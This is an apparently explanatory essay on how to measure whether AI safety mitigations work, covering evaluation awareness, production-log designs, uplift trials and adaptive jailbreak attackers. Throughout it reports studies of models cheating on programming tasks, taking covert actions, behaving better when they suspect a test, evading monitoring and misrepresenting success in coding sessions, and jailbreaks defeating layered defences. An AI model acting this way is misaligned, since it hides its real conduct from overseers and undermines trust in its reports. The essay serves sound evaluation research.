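A small experiment illustrates the second path. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Fable a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. In half of the conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

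| Share of runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

If the update from 5.1 to 5.2 counts as the mitigation, it reduced cheating by 40% without the line and by 87% with it. An evaluator using an obvious test would have reported an effect twice as large in percentage points. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. These figures come from one artificial environment. Both rows are tests, so neither shows the rate in real use.

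The same problem arose in a larger study of a mitigation for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

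The models also began to mention more often that they were being evaluated. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research, OpenAI's partner in the study, reports that such mentions rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of o3's runs and from 0.9% to 5.5% of o4-mini's. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from o3's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts.

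Even if every run in which the trained o3 mentioned evaluation would otherwise have contained a covert action, this stated awareness would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. However, a model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and these limits don't cover that.

OpenAI also tested the trained model on conversations that resemble production traffic, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for o3 on the main evaluations. OpenAI cautions that the two measures aren't directly comparable. It doesn't fully understand the difference but names awareness as one possible cause.

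Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions for a correct and an incorrect purpose. The gaps between test and production were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

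*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the framing of 200 harmful requests for 35 open models. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when they were told the situation was real. Because they complied slightly less when told the situation was real than when told about a grader, this comparison doesn't support the paper's description of benchmark results as an optimistic bound on how safely models behave in deployment. However, a sentence in a prompt is a weak substitute for real deployment.

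### How the UK AI Security Institute measures awareness

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the user and supplied the tool results. The researchers measured awareness in two ways.

Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its full reasoning. The results also depend on which versions of a conversation are counted, because the simulated user could rewind when the model voiced suspicion and try another approach. The last version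 tends to contain less suspicion than the earlier ones, so Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness in the last version, in any version, and on average over versions.

Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. The researchers either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation, or loaded one transcript into its context and asked whether it had been in an evaluation.

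To find out how models recognised a test, they used three sets of transcripts: real coding sessions by the Institute's staff, similar tasks rerun in the simulated environment, and sabotage scenarios in that environment. When the tasks were similar, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, but the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often noting how sensitive and high-stakes they were.

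Souly and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of being tested may be less damaging to an evaluation when it is caused by the task than when it is caused by an unrealistic environment. A deployed model given the same sensitive task would have the same reason to suspect a test, so it might behave the same way. This argument holds only if the tasks in the test also occur in deployment.

The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. This is some evidence of safety, but without any cases of sabotage, they could not measure how awareness affects sabotage. They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

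Knowing how often a model recognises tests doesn't show how much its behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness. Under its scoring rules, a score that high means the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the resulting change, and readers need that information to adjust the test results.

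### Are the models hiding something or trying to please?

When models behave better under observation, researchers often interpret this as scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models may instead be giving AI researchers what they seem to want, including interesting examples of misbehaviour, and supports this with three experiments.

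In the first, they told each model that it was deployed and asked whether it was in an evaluation. The models still said yes 15% to 55% of the time, and more often when the prompt resembled a researcher's writing. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test, yet models misbehave in supposedly unmonitored conditions. They acknowledge that this argument assumes a scheming model always acts on its suspicions. It might not if it considers the cues unreliable. A model that answers "evaluation" may also not have considered the possibility until it was asked.

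Baek and colleagues next examined the activations of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it processed examples of misbehaviour under monitored and unmonitored conditions. Features associated with ratings differed about three times as much between the conditions as any other group of features, including those associated with getting caught or protecting goals. Finally, training models to be more eager to please made them more sensitive to signs of evaluation. These results make the alternative plausible, but the researchers conclude only that current methods can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

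How to interpret a mitigation's results depends on why the model behaves differently in tests. If the model hides its misbehaviour in tests, the tests understate the harm in deployment. If it misbehaves to please researchers, the tests may overstate that harm, and training that makes the model less eager to please could reduce failures in tests while changing little for ordinary users.

### What production logs can show

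Researchers can avoid artificial tests by examining real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. These rates describe how often the behaviors occurred, but without a comparison they can't show whether a mitigation reduced them.

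Logs alone rarely give a fair comparison, because companies seldom assign requests to systems at random. Frauen and colleagues add that often only some outputs have labels. They call an effect identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If the only judge favours long responses and there are no human labels, the true effect is not identifiable, and more logs only make the biased estimate more precise.

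Suppose a company switches on a mitigation in region A at the beginning of March but leaves region B without it until May. It also installs a more sensitive detector in both regions in March. The detector counts harmful responses per 10,000 conversations:

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, with the mitigation from March | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Region B, without the mitigation | 30 | 36 | +6 |

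A simple comparison of February and April in region A suggests a reduction of 25%. But the count in region B rose by 6, perhaps because of the new detector or because users changed. Difference-in-differences subtracts that rise from the change in region A:

−10 − 6 = −16 per 10,000 conversations

This assumes parallel trends, meaning that the count in region A would also have risen by 6 without the mitigation. If the new detector instead catches 20% more harmful responses in each region, it would raise a count of 30 by 6 but a count of 40 by 8. Region A would then have reached 48 without the mitigation, and the mitigation's effect would be −18. We can't tell from the table which assumption is right, but data from earlier months could help by showing whether the two regions usually change by similar amounts or by similar percentages.

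A random holdout needs neither assumption. The company leaves the old system in place for, say, a randomly chosen 5% of users. Both groups use the product in the same month, and the same detector checks their conversations. If there are a million conversations and the rate without the mitigation is 48 per 10,000, the holdout's 50,000 conversations would contain about 240 harmful responses. The margin of error would be about 6 per 10,000, or more if a few users account for many of the responses. If the mitigation lowers the rate by 18 per 10,000, users in the holdout would also receive about 90 harmful responses that it would have prevented. A company might reasonably consider that unacceptable for conversations about suicide.

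A staggered rollout reduces this drawback. The company gives everyone the mitigation over several weeks, in random order, and each week compares users who have it with users still waiting. The comparison ends when the last group receives the mitigation, so it can't measure long-term effects. If the effect grows or fades with time, groups that received the mitigation early are also a poor baseline for later ones.

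Production figures such as OpenAI's 65% are easiest to interpret when they come from one of these randomised designs. But randomisation doesn't prevent the detector from making different errors on the two systems, or users in one group from sharing jailbreaks with the other.

### From harmful outputs to harm

A fall in harmful outputs may prevent little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The counterfactual is what the person could do with search engines, public documents and ordinary software.

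They recommend comparing people with conventional tools, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The uplift ratio is

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has made a new capability available. In small studies, an infinite ratio can also arise by chance, since a group of ten people who each have a 10% chance of success without AI would have no successes about 35% of the time.

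To evaluate a mitigation this way, researchers need one group with conventional tools, one that also has the unmitigated model, and one that also has the mitigated model. The mitigation's benefit is the difference in success between the last two. People with the mitigated model still have the conventional tools, so the benefit can't be much larger than the uplift from the unmitigated model, unless the mitigated model misleads them. If that uplift is zero, a filter could block every dangerous answer without preventing any harm. (This reasoning applies to outputs that help someone do something. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the output may do the damage directly.)

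The largest public trial of uplift in laboratory biology found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein, used as a safe proxy for a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

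| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Typical task, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The last row comes from a Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing the results. People with language models also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

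The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help, because so few people completed the core tasks that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete them. Both intervals still exclude a fivefold uplift for these participants, tasks and models. Vaccaro and colleagues give an uplift of that size as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, since newer models and more skilled users might do better. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

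The trial also shows how hard it would be to demonstrate that a mitigation prevents this kind of harm. Suppose unfiltered models raised completion from 6.6% to 10%, and turning on the classifiers removed the whole increase. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) groups 33 guidelines for such studies under five principles. Four are kinds of validity: whether the outcome measures the intended ability, whether AI access caused the difference, where the finding applies, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth is transparency, so that others can repeat and check the work.

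Some of the threats it lists are specific to AI. People in the control group may use AI without permission, participants may pass on what they learn, and companies may update the models during the study. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to the AI group partway through. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version. Without a fixed version, the trial estimates the effect of access to whichever models the three companies offered that summer.

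The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, to avoid false discoveries. Vaccaro and colleagues instead prefer 0.05 with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because missing a dangerous uplift is worse than a false alarm. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). This difference counts as a warning at the 0.05 threshold but not at 0.005. It is also weaker evidence than the main comparison, because access to the models could have affected who kept attending.

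Which threshold is cautious depends on the claim. A loose threshold makes it easier to conclude that a model is dangerous, but also that a mitigation works. A developer who claims that a mitigation has eliminated uplift needs more than a non-significant difference from the internet-only group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any remaining uplift is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

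## What if users and attackers respond to the mitigation?

People who want a harmful answer often keep trying after the first refusal. In the ten-prompt example, the filter's effect shrank from 40 percentage points to 20 once two of the four blocked users found another way to ask. Both figures are correct, but they correspond to different estimands, the filter's effect before users adapt and its effect afterwards.

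### Fixed and adapted strategies

Let s stand for the attackers' strategy, which covers what they ask for, how they word it and when they give up. The outcome is then Y(a, s). If s(a) is the strategy attackers settle on when the system is in condition a, the two estimands are:

- fixed-strategy effect = E[Y(1, s(0)) − Y(0, s(0))]
- adapted effect = E[Y(1, s(1)) − Y(0, s(0))]

The difference between them, E[Y(1, s(1)) − Y(1, s(0))], is the harm that attackers restore by adapting to the mitigation. It can be negative if refusals discourage people who would have succeeded with their next request.

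The fixed-strategy effect shows whether a mitigation stops the attacks already in circulation. It is also close to the effect that matters for users who aren't attacking anything, such as someone in distress who types whatever comes to mind. The adapted effect shows how much protection remains after attackers have worked on the mitigation, which matters more for weapons instructions. But it has no definite value until the author states how much time, skill and money the attackers have, because s(1) after a day may be very different from s(1) after a year. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends testing with both held-out attacks and new attacks on the defended system, to distinguish a broad gain in robustness from suppression of particular attacks.

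Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, collected the data needed to compare the two effects. One defence they tested sends the model several slightly garbled copies of each prompt, then answers or refuses depending on what the majority of the responses do. They ran an automated search for prompts that worked on the bare model and a separate search for ones that worked on the defended model. Then they tried both sets of 100 prompts on both systems, using two older open models.

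| Success rate | Vicuna, bare | Vicuna, defended | Llama 2, bare | Llama 2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts found against the bare model | 76% | 54% | 15% | 17% |
| Prompts found against the defended model | 74% | 60% | 42% | 53% |

On Vicuna, the fixed-strategy effect is −22 points (from 76% to 54%) and the adapted effect is −16 (from 76% to 60%). On Llama 2, the fixed-strategy effect is +2 points and the adapted effect appears to be +38, which would mean the defence more than tripled the harm. Most of that increase comes from a poor search for attacks on the undefended model. The prompts found against the defended model also worked 42% of the time on the undefended one, so an attacker there could have done much better than 15%. On those stronger prompts the defence added 11 points, which could be chance. An author who reports an adapted effect therefore has to make sure that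 the attackers searched equally well under both conditions.

### Ten attempts against a layered defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares the usual static test, which sends each listed prompt once, with a test that gives an attacker ten attempts. It uses 300 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker was a third language model, which wrote a prompt, read the reply and revised the prompt until it succeeded or ran out of attempts.

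Two of the defences change only the input. The self-reminder adds a note telling the model to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting marks the user's message as data rather than instructions. The layered defence uses both, then has the model reread its answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful.

| Attack success rate | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
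|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that, on Qwen, static tests report roughly three times more protection than the defences provide against ten attempts. That factor is in line with the rise in attack success on the defended models, which was 2.6-fold to 4.6-fold. But success on the undefended model also more than doubled, so the threefold figure describes how much more harm gets through a defended model than the static test suggests, rather than a loss of protection. The layered defence lowered attack success on Qwen by 24.3 percentage points in the static test and by 29.3 points against ten attempts, so the static test understated the absolute reduction. It overstated the relative reduction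 by a factor of 1.8, since that fell from 71% to 39%. On Llama, the relative reduction fell from 82% to 75%.

The static test was also a poor guide to which defence to choose. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting did not differ significantly in that test, but with ten attempts the attacker defeated spotlighting almost twice as often as it defeated the self-reminder.

Most of the rise came from repeated attempts, and little came from adaptation in the sense of s(a). On a sample of 100 behaviours with Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies from the attacker, which learned only that each attempt had failed. In the static test, attacks succeeded on 33 behaviours against the undefended model and 11 against the layered defence. With ten blind attempts, these figures rose to 70 and 41. When the attacker could read the replies, they were 72 and 48. The defence's effect was therefore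 22 points in the static test, 29 with ten blind attempts and 24 with ten informed ones. Reading the replies may have reduced the defence's effect by 5 points, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Attackers respond to the whole system, so testing each defence separately can't show how well a combination will work. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six defences one at a time on Vicuna and found that 47.3% of harmful behaviours got past all six. When they attacked the six combined, 57.3% got through. The best single defence had let through 64.7%, so combining them reduced the rate by 7.4 percentage points instead of the 17.4 expected from the separate tests.

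### How MLCommons pairs its tests

The industry consortium MLCommons uses a design that holds the system fixed and varies the strategy. For Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, each of 264 harmful requests serves as its own baseline. They send it to a system in plain form, send it again after disguising it with a known jailbreak technique, and apply the same generation settings and judge to both. The difference between the two unsafe-response rates is the Resilience Gap:

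Resilience Gap = E[Y(a, attack) − Y(a, plain)]

Across eight open models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points.

This gap is the effect of the attacks, not of a mitigation, because the system has the same safeguards both times. To evaluate a mitigation, a developer has to run the whole benchmark with and without it and compare the rates of unsafe responses. Comparing only the gaps can mislead. Suppose a mitigation lowers unsafe responses from 10% to 2% on plain requests and from 20% to 15% on disguised ones. Both rates fall, but the gap widens from 10 points to 13. The published results show a similar pattern across types of harm. Violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe responses to plain requests (1.56%) and the largest gap (15.11 points), while sexual content had the highest rate (20.31%) and a negative gap (−2.64 points).

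The attackers in this benchmark can't adapt, because each sends only one message, using a technique from earlier research or from practitioners. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts private so that developers can't train their models on them.

Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. They may not have understood the disguised requests, they may have recognised the disguise and refused, or the judge may have misclassified their answers. On a set of responses labelled by people, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. With those error rates, it would be expected to flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all of them were safe. The benchmark's overall rates are far lower, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses there than on the labelled set. Readers therefore can't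 use the published error rates to correct the gap between disguised and plain requests.

### When accounts affect one another

Someone who finds a wording that defeats a filter can post it online for others to use, and someone whose account is banned can open another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Its customers wanted to copy the capabilities of Anthropic's models rather than obtain harmful outputs, but replacement accounts can also undermine bans for other kinds of misuse.

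Users can also move to other models. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the same user asked ChatGPT about two weeks later to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation used models that its staff ran themselves, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The posts that OpenAI found attracted very little attention, and nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made them more effective. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), noted that the people the company banned increasingly seemed to use several models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National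 Cyber Security Centre has seen attackers use cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

With this kind of displacement, a mitigation's effect on the company's harmful outputs and its effect on the total are separate estimands. If a mitigation prevents 100 harmful outputs but users get 60 of them elsewhere, the company's harmful outputs fall by 100 and the total falls by only 40.

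Interference within one product is harder to deal with, because it can bias even a randomised test. Let p be the share of accounts that have the mitigation, and let Y(a, p) be the outcome for an account in condition a when that share is p. A pilot on 5% of accounts estimates the first of these effects, while the company probably wants to know the second:

- pilot effect = E[Y(1, 5%) − Y(0, 5%)]
- rollout effect = E[Y(1, 100%) − Y(0, 0%)]

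In both of the following invented cases, attackers achieve 20% of their harmful goals when no account has the filter.

| | Pilot: with filter | Pilot: without filter | Pilot effect | Full rollout: with filter | Rollout effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers share a workaround | 5% | 20% | −15 points | 14% | −6 points |
| Attackers lose their practice accounts | 12% | 20% | −8 points | 4% | −16 points |

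In the first case, the pilot affects so few people that nobody looks for a workaround. After the rollout somebody finds one and posts it, so the pilot overstated the effect by a factor of 2.5. In the second case, attackers develop their jailbreaks on unfiltered accounts, and some of these also work on filtered ones. The full rollout removes the unfiltered accounts, so attackers develop fewer jailbreaks, and the pilot measured only half of the effect.

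Replacement accounts can make a useless mitigation look effective. Suppose 1,000 people each obtain ten harmful outputs a month, and a company tests a rule that bans an account after two harmful outputs. It applies the rule to a random 5% of accounts, which then produce two harmful outputs each instead of ten, an apparent reduction of 80%. But if each banned person opens a new account, which will usually be outside the test, they can get the other eight outputs there, and the monthly total stays at 10,000. After a full rollout, anyone willing to open five accounts still gets all ten. Counting outputs per person would reveal this, but the company would have to link each person's accounts, which these users are trying to prevent.

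A random holdout, in which a few accounts go without the mitigation, can also mislead, because attackers have already adapted to the mitigated version. On Llama 2, the prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed found against the defended model were also much stronger against the undefended one. In a holdout where attackers used those prompts, the attack success rate would be 53% without the defence and 42% with it, even though attackers who had never encountered the defence succeeded only 15% of the time against the undefended model.

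A company can learn how much accounts affect one another by varying the share that get the mitigation. For example, it could give the mitigation to 10% of accounts in some countries and 90% in others, choosing the countries at random. If accounts with the mitigation produce more harm in the 90% countries than in the 10% countries, attackers there are probably sharing workarounds. Jailbreaks spread across borders, so this design would miss some of the spillover. Gelman argues in *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* that serious applied work now models such spillovers directly instead of trying to show that they don't matter.

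### Average effects and worst cases

Some security researchers would object to all of these averages. If 999 attackers fail and one finds a method that always works, the average success rate is 0.1%, but the successful attacker can share the method with the rest. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, without artificial limits on computing power. They tailored attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

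This is a good reason not to average over attackers, but a worst case can still be an estimand. Let S be a stated set of strategies that attackers could carry out within a stated budget. The worst case under condition a is

W(a) = max over s in S of E[Y(a, s)]

and the mitigation's effect on it is W(1) − W(0). The worst strategy may differ between the two conditions. Cryptographers already define security in a similar way, as Nasr and colleagues note, by considering every attacker who satisfies certain computational assumptions.

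The disagreement is partly about what resources to assume attackers have. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks that are worth the effort. They define risk as a function of the model, the attack method and the number of queries, and plot it against the computation used. Nasr and colleagues set a much stricter standard and would not credit a defence with cryptographic-style security if a cluster of ordinary hardware could defeat it in a day.

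Results from Ehghaghi and colleagues show how much the choice between an average and a worst case can matter. They tested Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training against three kinds of attack, each with ten steps.

| Attack success rate | Original | Safety-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internals | 36% | 67% | +31 points |
| Rewriting by a second model | 98% | 75% | −23 points |
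| Stock templates | 86% | 83% | −3 points |
| Average of the three | 73% | 75% | +2 points |
| Worst of the three | 98% | 83% | −15 points |

The safety training made things slightly worse on average, but it lowered the success rate of the best available attack by 15 percentage points. A third possible estimand is the effort an attacker needs. The minimum computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose by 16% after the training.

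When the list of attacks is short, as it is here, researchers can try every strategy in S. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does something similar for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It reports the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each defence. Some defences with low success rates for static attacks had success rates of up to 50% for adaptive ones.

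If S is every attack a skilled person could devise in a month, nobody can try them all, so the best attack found gives only a lower bound on W(a). Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, among other defences, a separate model that screens prompts and responses. It let through 3% of attacks from their main search, but 19% from a different kind of attacker that did about a thirtieth as much searching. Since W(1) and W(0) are both uncertain in this way, the estimated effect can be too high or too low.

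One successful attack can refute a claim that a mitigation gives strong worst-case protection. If an attack within the budget succeeds 95% of the time against the mitigated system, the mitigation can't have lowered the worst-case success rate by more than 5 points, because the rate without it can't exceed 100%. Even many failed attacks are much weaker evidence for the claim, because the attackers may have missed an attack that works.

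## What should a paper state about its counterfactual?

Readers can judge a claim of worst-case protection only if the paper states the attacker's budget, the comparator, the prompts, the judge and the rule for counting attempts. Social scientists, drug regulators and epidemiologists have all struggled with published effects that lacked this kind of information, and AI evaluators can borrow many of their solutions.

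### Where the practice comes from

*What Is Your Estimand?*, by Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, distinguishes the theoretical estimand, the quantity a researcher wants to know, from the empirical estimand, a quantity that could be learned from observable data. For a filter, the theoretical estimand might be the fall in harmful answers to real users, and the empirical estimand might be the difference between two rates on a list of prompts. Inferring the first from the second requires assumptions about the prompts, the judge and the users. A reader who doesn't know the theoretical estimand can't tell which assumptions to check.

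Clinical trials have had formal rules on this since the International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). Regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards through the Council. The US regulator, the FDA, adopted the text as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under these rules, trial planners specify the treatments, the population, the outcome variable and a summary measure, such as a difference in means. They also say how they will handle intercurrent events, which are events after treatment starts that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists, such as a patient stopping the drug, adding another one or dying.

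The handling of these events can change the answer a great deal. Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, describe a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. The difference in a measure of long-term blood sugar was 0.18 percentage points if one supposes that everyone kept to the regimen and took nothing else. It was 0.09 points regardless of what patients took. (Neither difference was statistically significant.)

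Epidemiologists often have no trial, only records of what doctors prescribed. In target trial emulation, they write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then match each part as closely as the records allow. The protocol covers who is eligible, the treatments, how patients are assigned to them, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcomes, the causal contrast and the analysis. According to *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics*, all of these except the analysis define the estimand. *Target Trial Emulation* dates the first such study to 2008 and the name to 2016.

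Describing the target trial, meaning the randomized experiment the analysis is trying to imitate, is useful for anyone who evaluates a mitigation from production logs. Suppose a chatbot shows a safety reminder after 30 messages, and the company ends any conversation in which it detects a harmful output. The company then compares conversations that received the reminder with those that didn't. Every conversation in the first group got through 30 messages without a detected harmful output, so the reminder will look protective even if it does nothing. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Describing the target trial exposes the mistake, because the trial would start with conversations that had reached message 30, show the reminder to a random half, and count harmful outputs after that point.

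*Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a finding that 70% of 200 sampled observational drug studies had at least one bias caused by their design. An analysis of logs is still observational even if the paper states its target trial. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects to the word "emulation" because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding.

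The attributes of a clinical estimand carry over to mitigations fairly directly:

| Attribute in ICH's rules | In a mitigation claim |
|---|---|
| Treatments | The mitigation, the comparator and what stays the same in both |
| Population | The prompts and users, plus the attackers and their budget |
| Variable | What counts as a harmful output, who judges it, and over how many attempts |
| Intercurrent events | Refusals, cut-off answers, filter errors |
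| Summary measure | A difference or ratio between rates |

The attacker is the main addition to what a drug trial would state, since few trials have to consider an opponent who studies the drug and looks for ways around it.

### Refusals, cut-off answers and filter errors

Consider an evaluator who tests an output filter on 2,000 prompts. The system gives 80 harmful answers without the filter and 40 with it. On 100 of the prompts, the filter times out and the system sends the answer unchecked. ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each asks a different question about those timeouts:

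| Strategy | Question about the timeouts |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many harmful answers do users receive, timeouts included? |
| Hypothetical | How many would they receive if the filter never timed out? |
| Composite | How often do users receive an answer that is harmful or unchecked? |
| While on treatment | How many harmful answers do users receive before the first timeout in a conversation? |
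| Principal stratum | What is the effect on prompts that would never cause a timeout? |

Suppose 8 of the 40 harmful answers got through during timeouts, and the filter blocks 6 of those 8 when the evaluator reruns it. Under the treatment policy strategy, harmful answers fall from 80 to 40, or by 2.0 percentage points. Under the hypothetical strategy, they fall to 34, or by 2.3 points. Under the composite strategy, failures rise from 80 to 132 because the other 92 timeouts also count as failures. A company deciding whether to switch the filter on needs the treatment policy figure, while an engineer deciding whether to fix the timeouts needs the hypothetical one.

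The evaluator has to decide whether cut-off answers are intercurrent events. If the product stops every answer at 1,000 tokens, a cut-off answer is what the user gets, and the judge should assess it as it stands. If only the test has that limit, the rest of the answer is missing data, and the judge may rate an answer harmless because the dangerous part was cut off. This would bias the comparison if the mitigation makes answers longer, for example by adding a warning at the start.

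A refusal counts as a harmless outcome when the evaluator counts harmful outputs across all prompts, but it distorts the comparison when the evaluator looks only at the prompts that got an answer. For example, a model might answer all of 100 prompts, 40 of them harmfully. After safety training, it might refuse 60 and answer the other 40, 20 of them harmfully. The number of harmful outputs would fall by half, but the harmful share of answers would rise from 40% to 50%. This is why ICH warns against comparing groups that researchers select by what happened after treatment.

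### A one-page statement

The evaluator of the output filter could put everything a reader needs in a one-page table. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, and "none" is an acceptable entry.

| Field | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Output filter, version 1.3, which replaces any answer scoring 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal | Configuration file |
| Comparator | The same system with the filter off | Logs show no calls to the filter |
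| Held fixed | Model version, system prompt, temperature of 0.7, input filter on; a new answer to each prompt in each condition | Logged settings |
| Target population | Single-message requests in English about fraud; 2,000 drawn at random from one month's traffic | Sampling code; none for other languages or months |
| Attacker and budget | Ordinary users who make one attempt and don't know about the filter | None for users who try again |
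| Outcome and judge | Usable help with fraud, according to a written rubric and a language model judge | People relabelled every flagged answer and 200 others from each condition |
| Aggregation | One answer per prompt; cut-off and unchecked answers count as users receive them | Complete logs |
| Summary measure | Fall in the share of prompts with a harmful answer; ratio of the shares as a supplement | Counts for each pair of answers |
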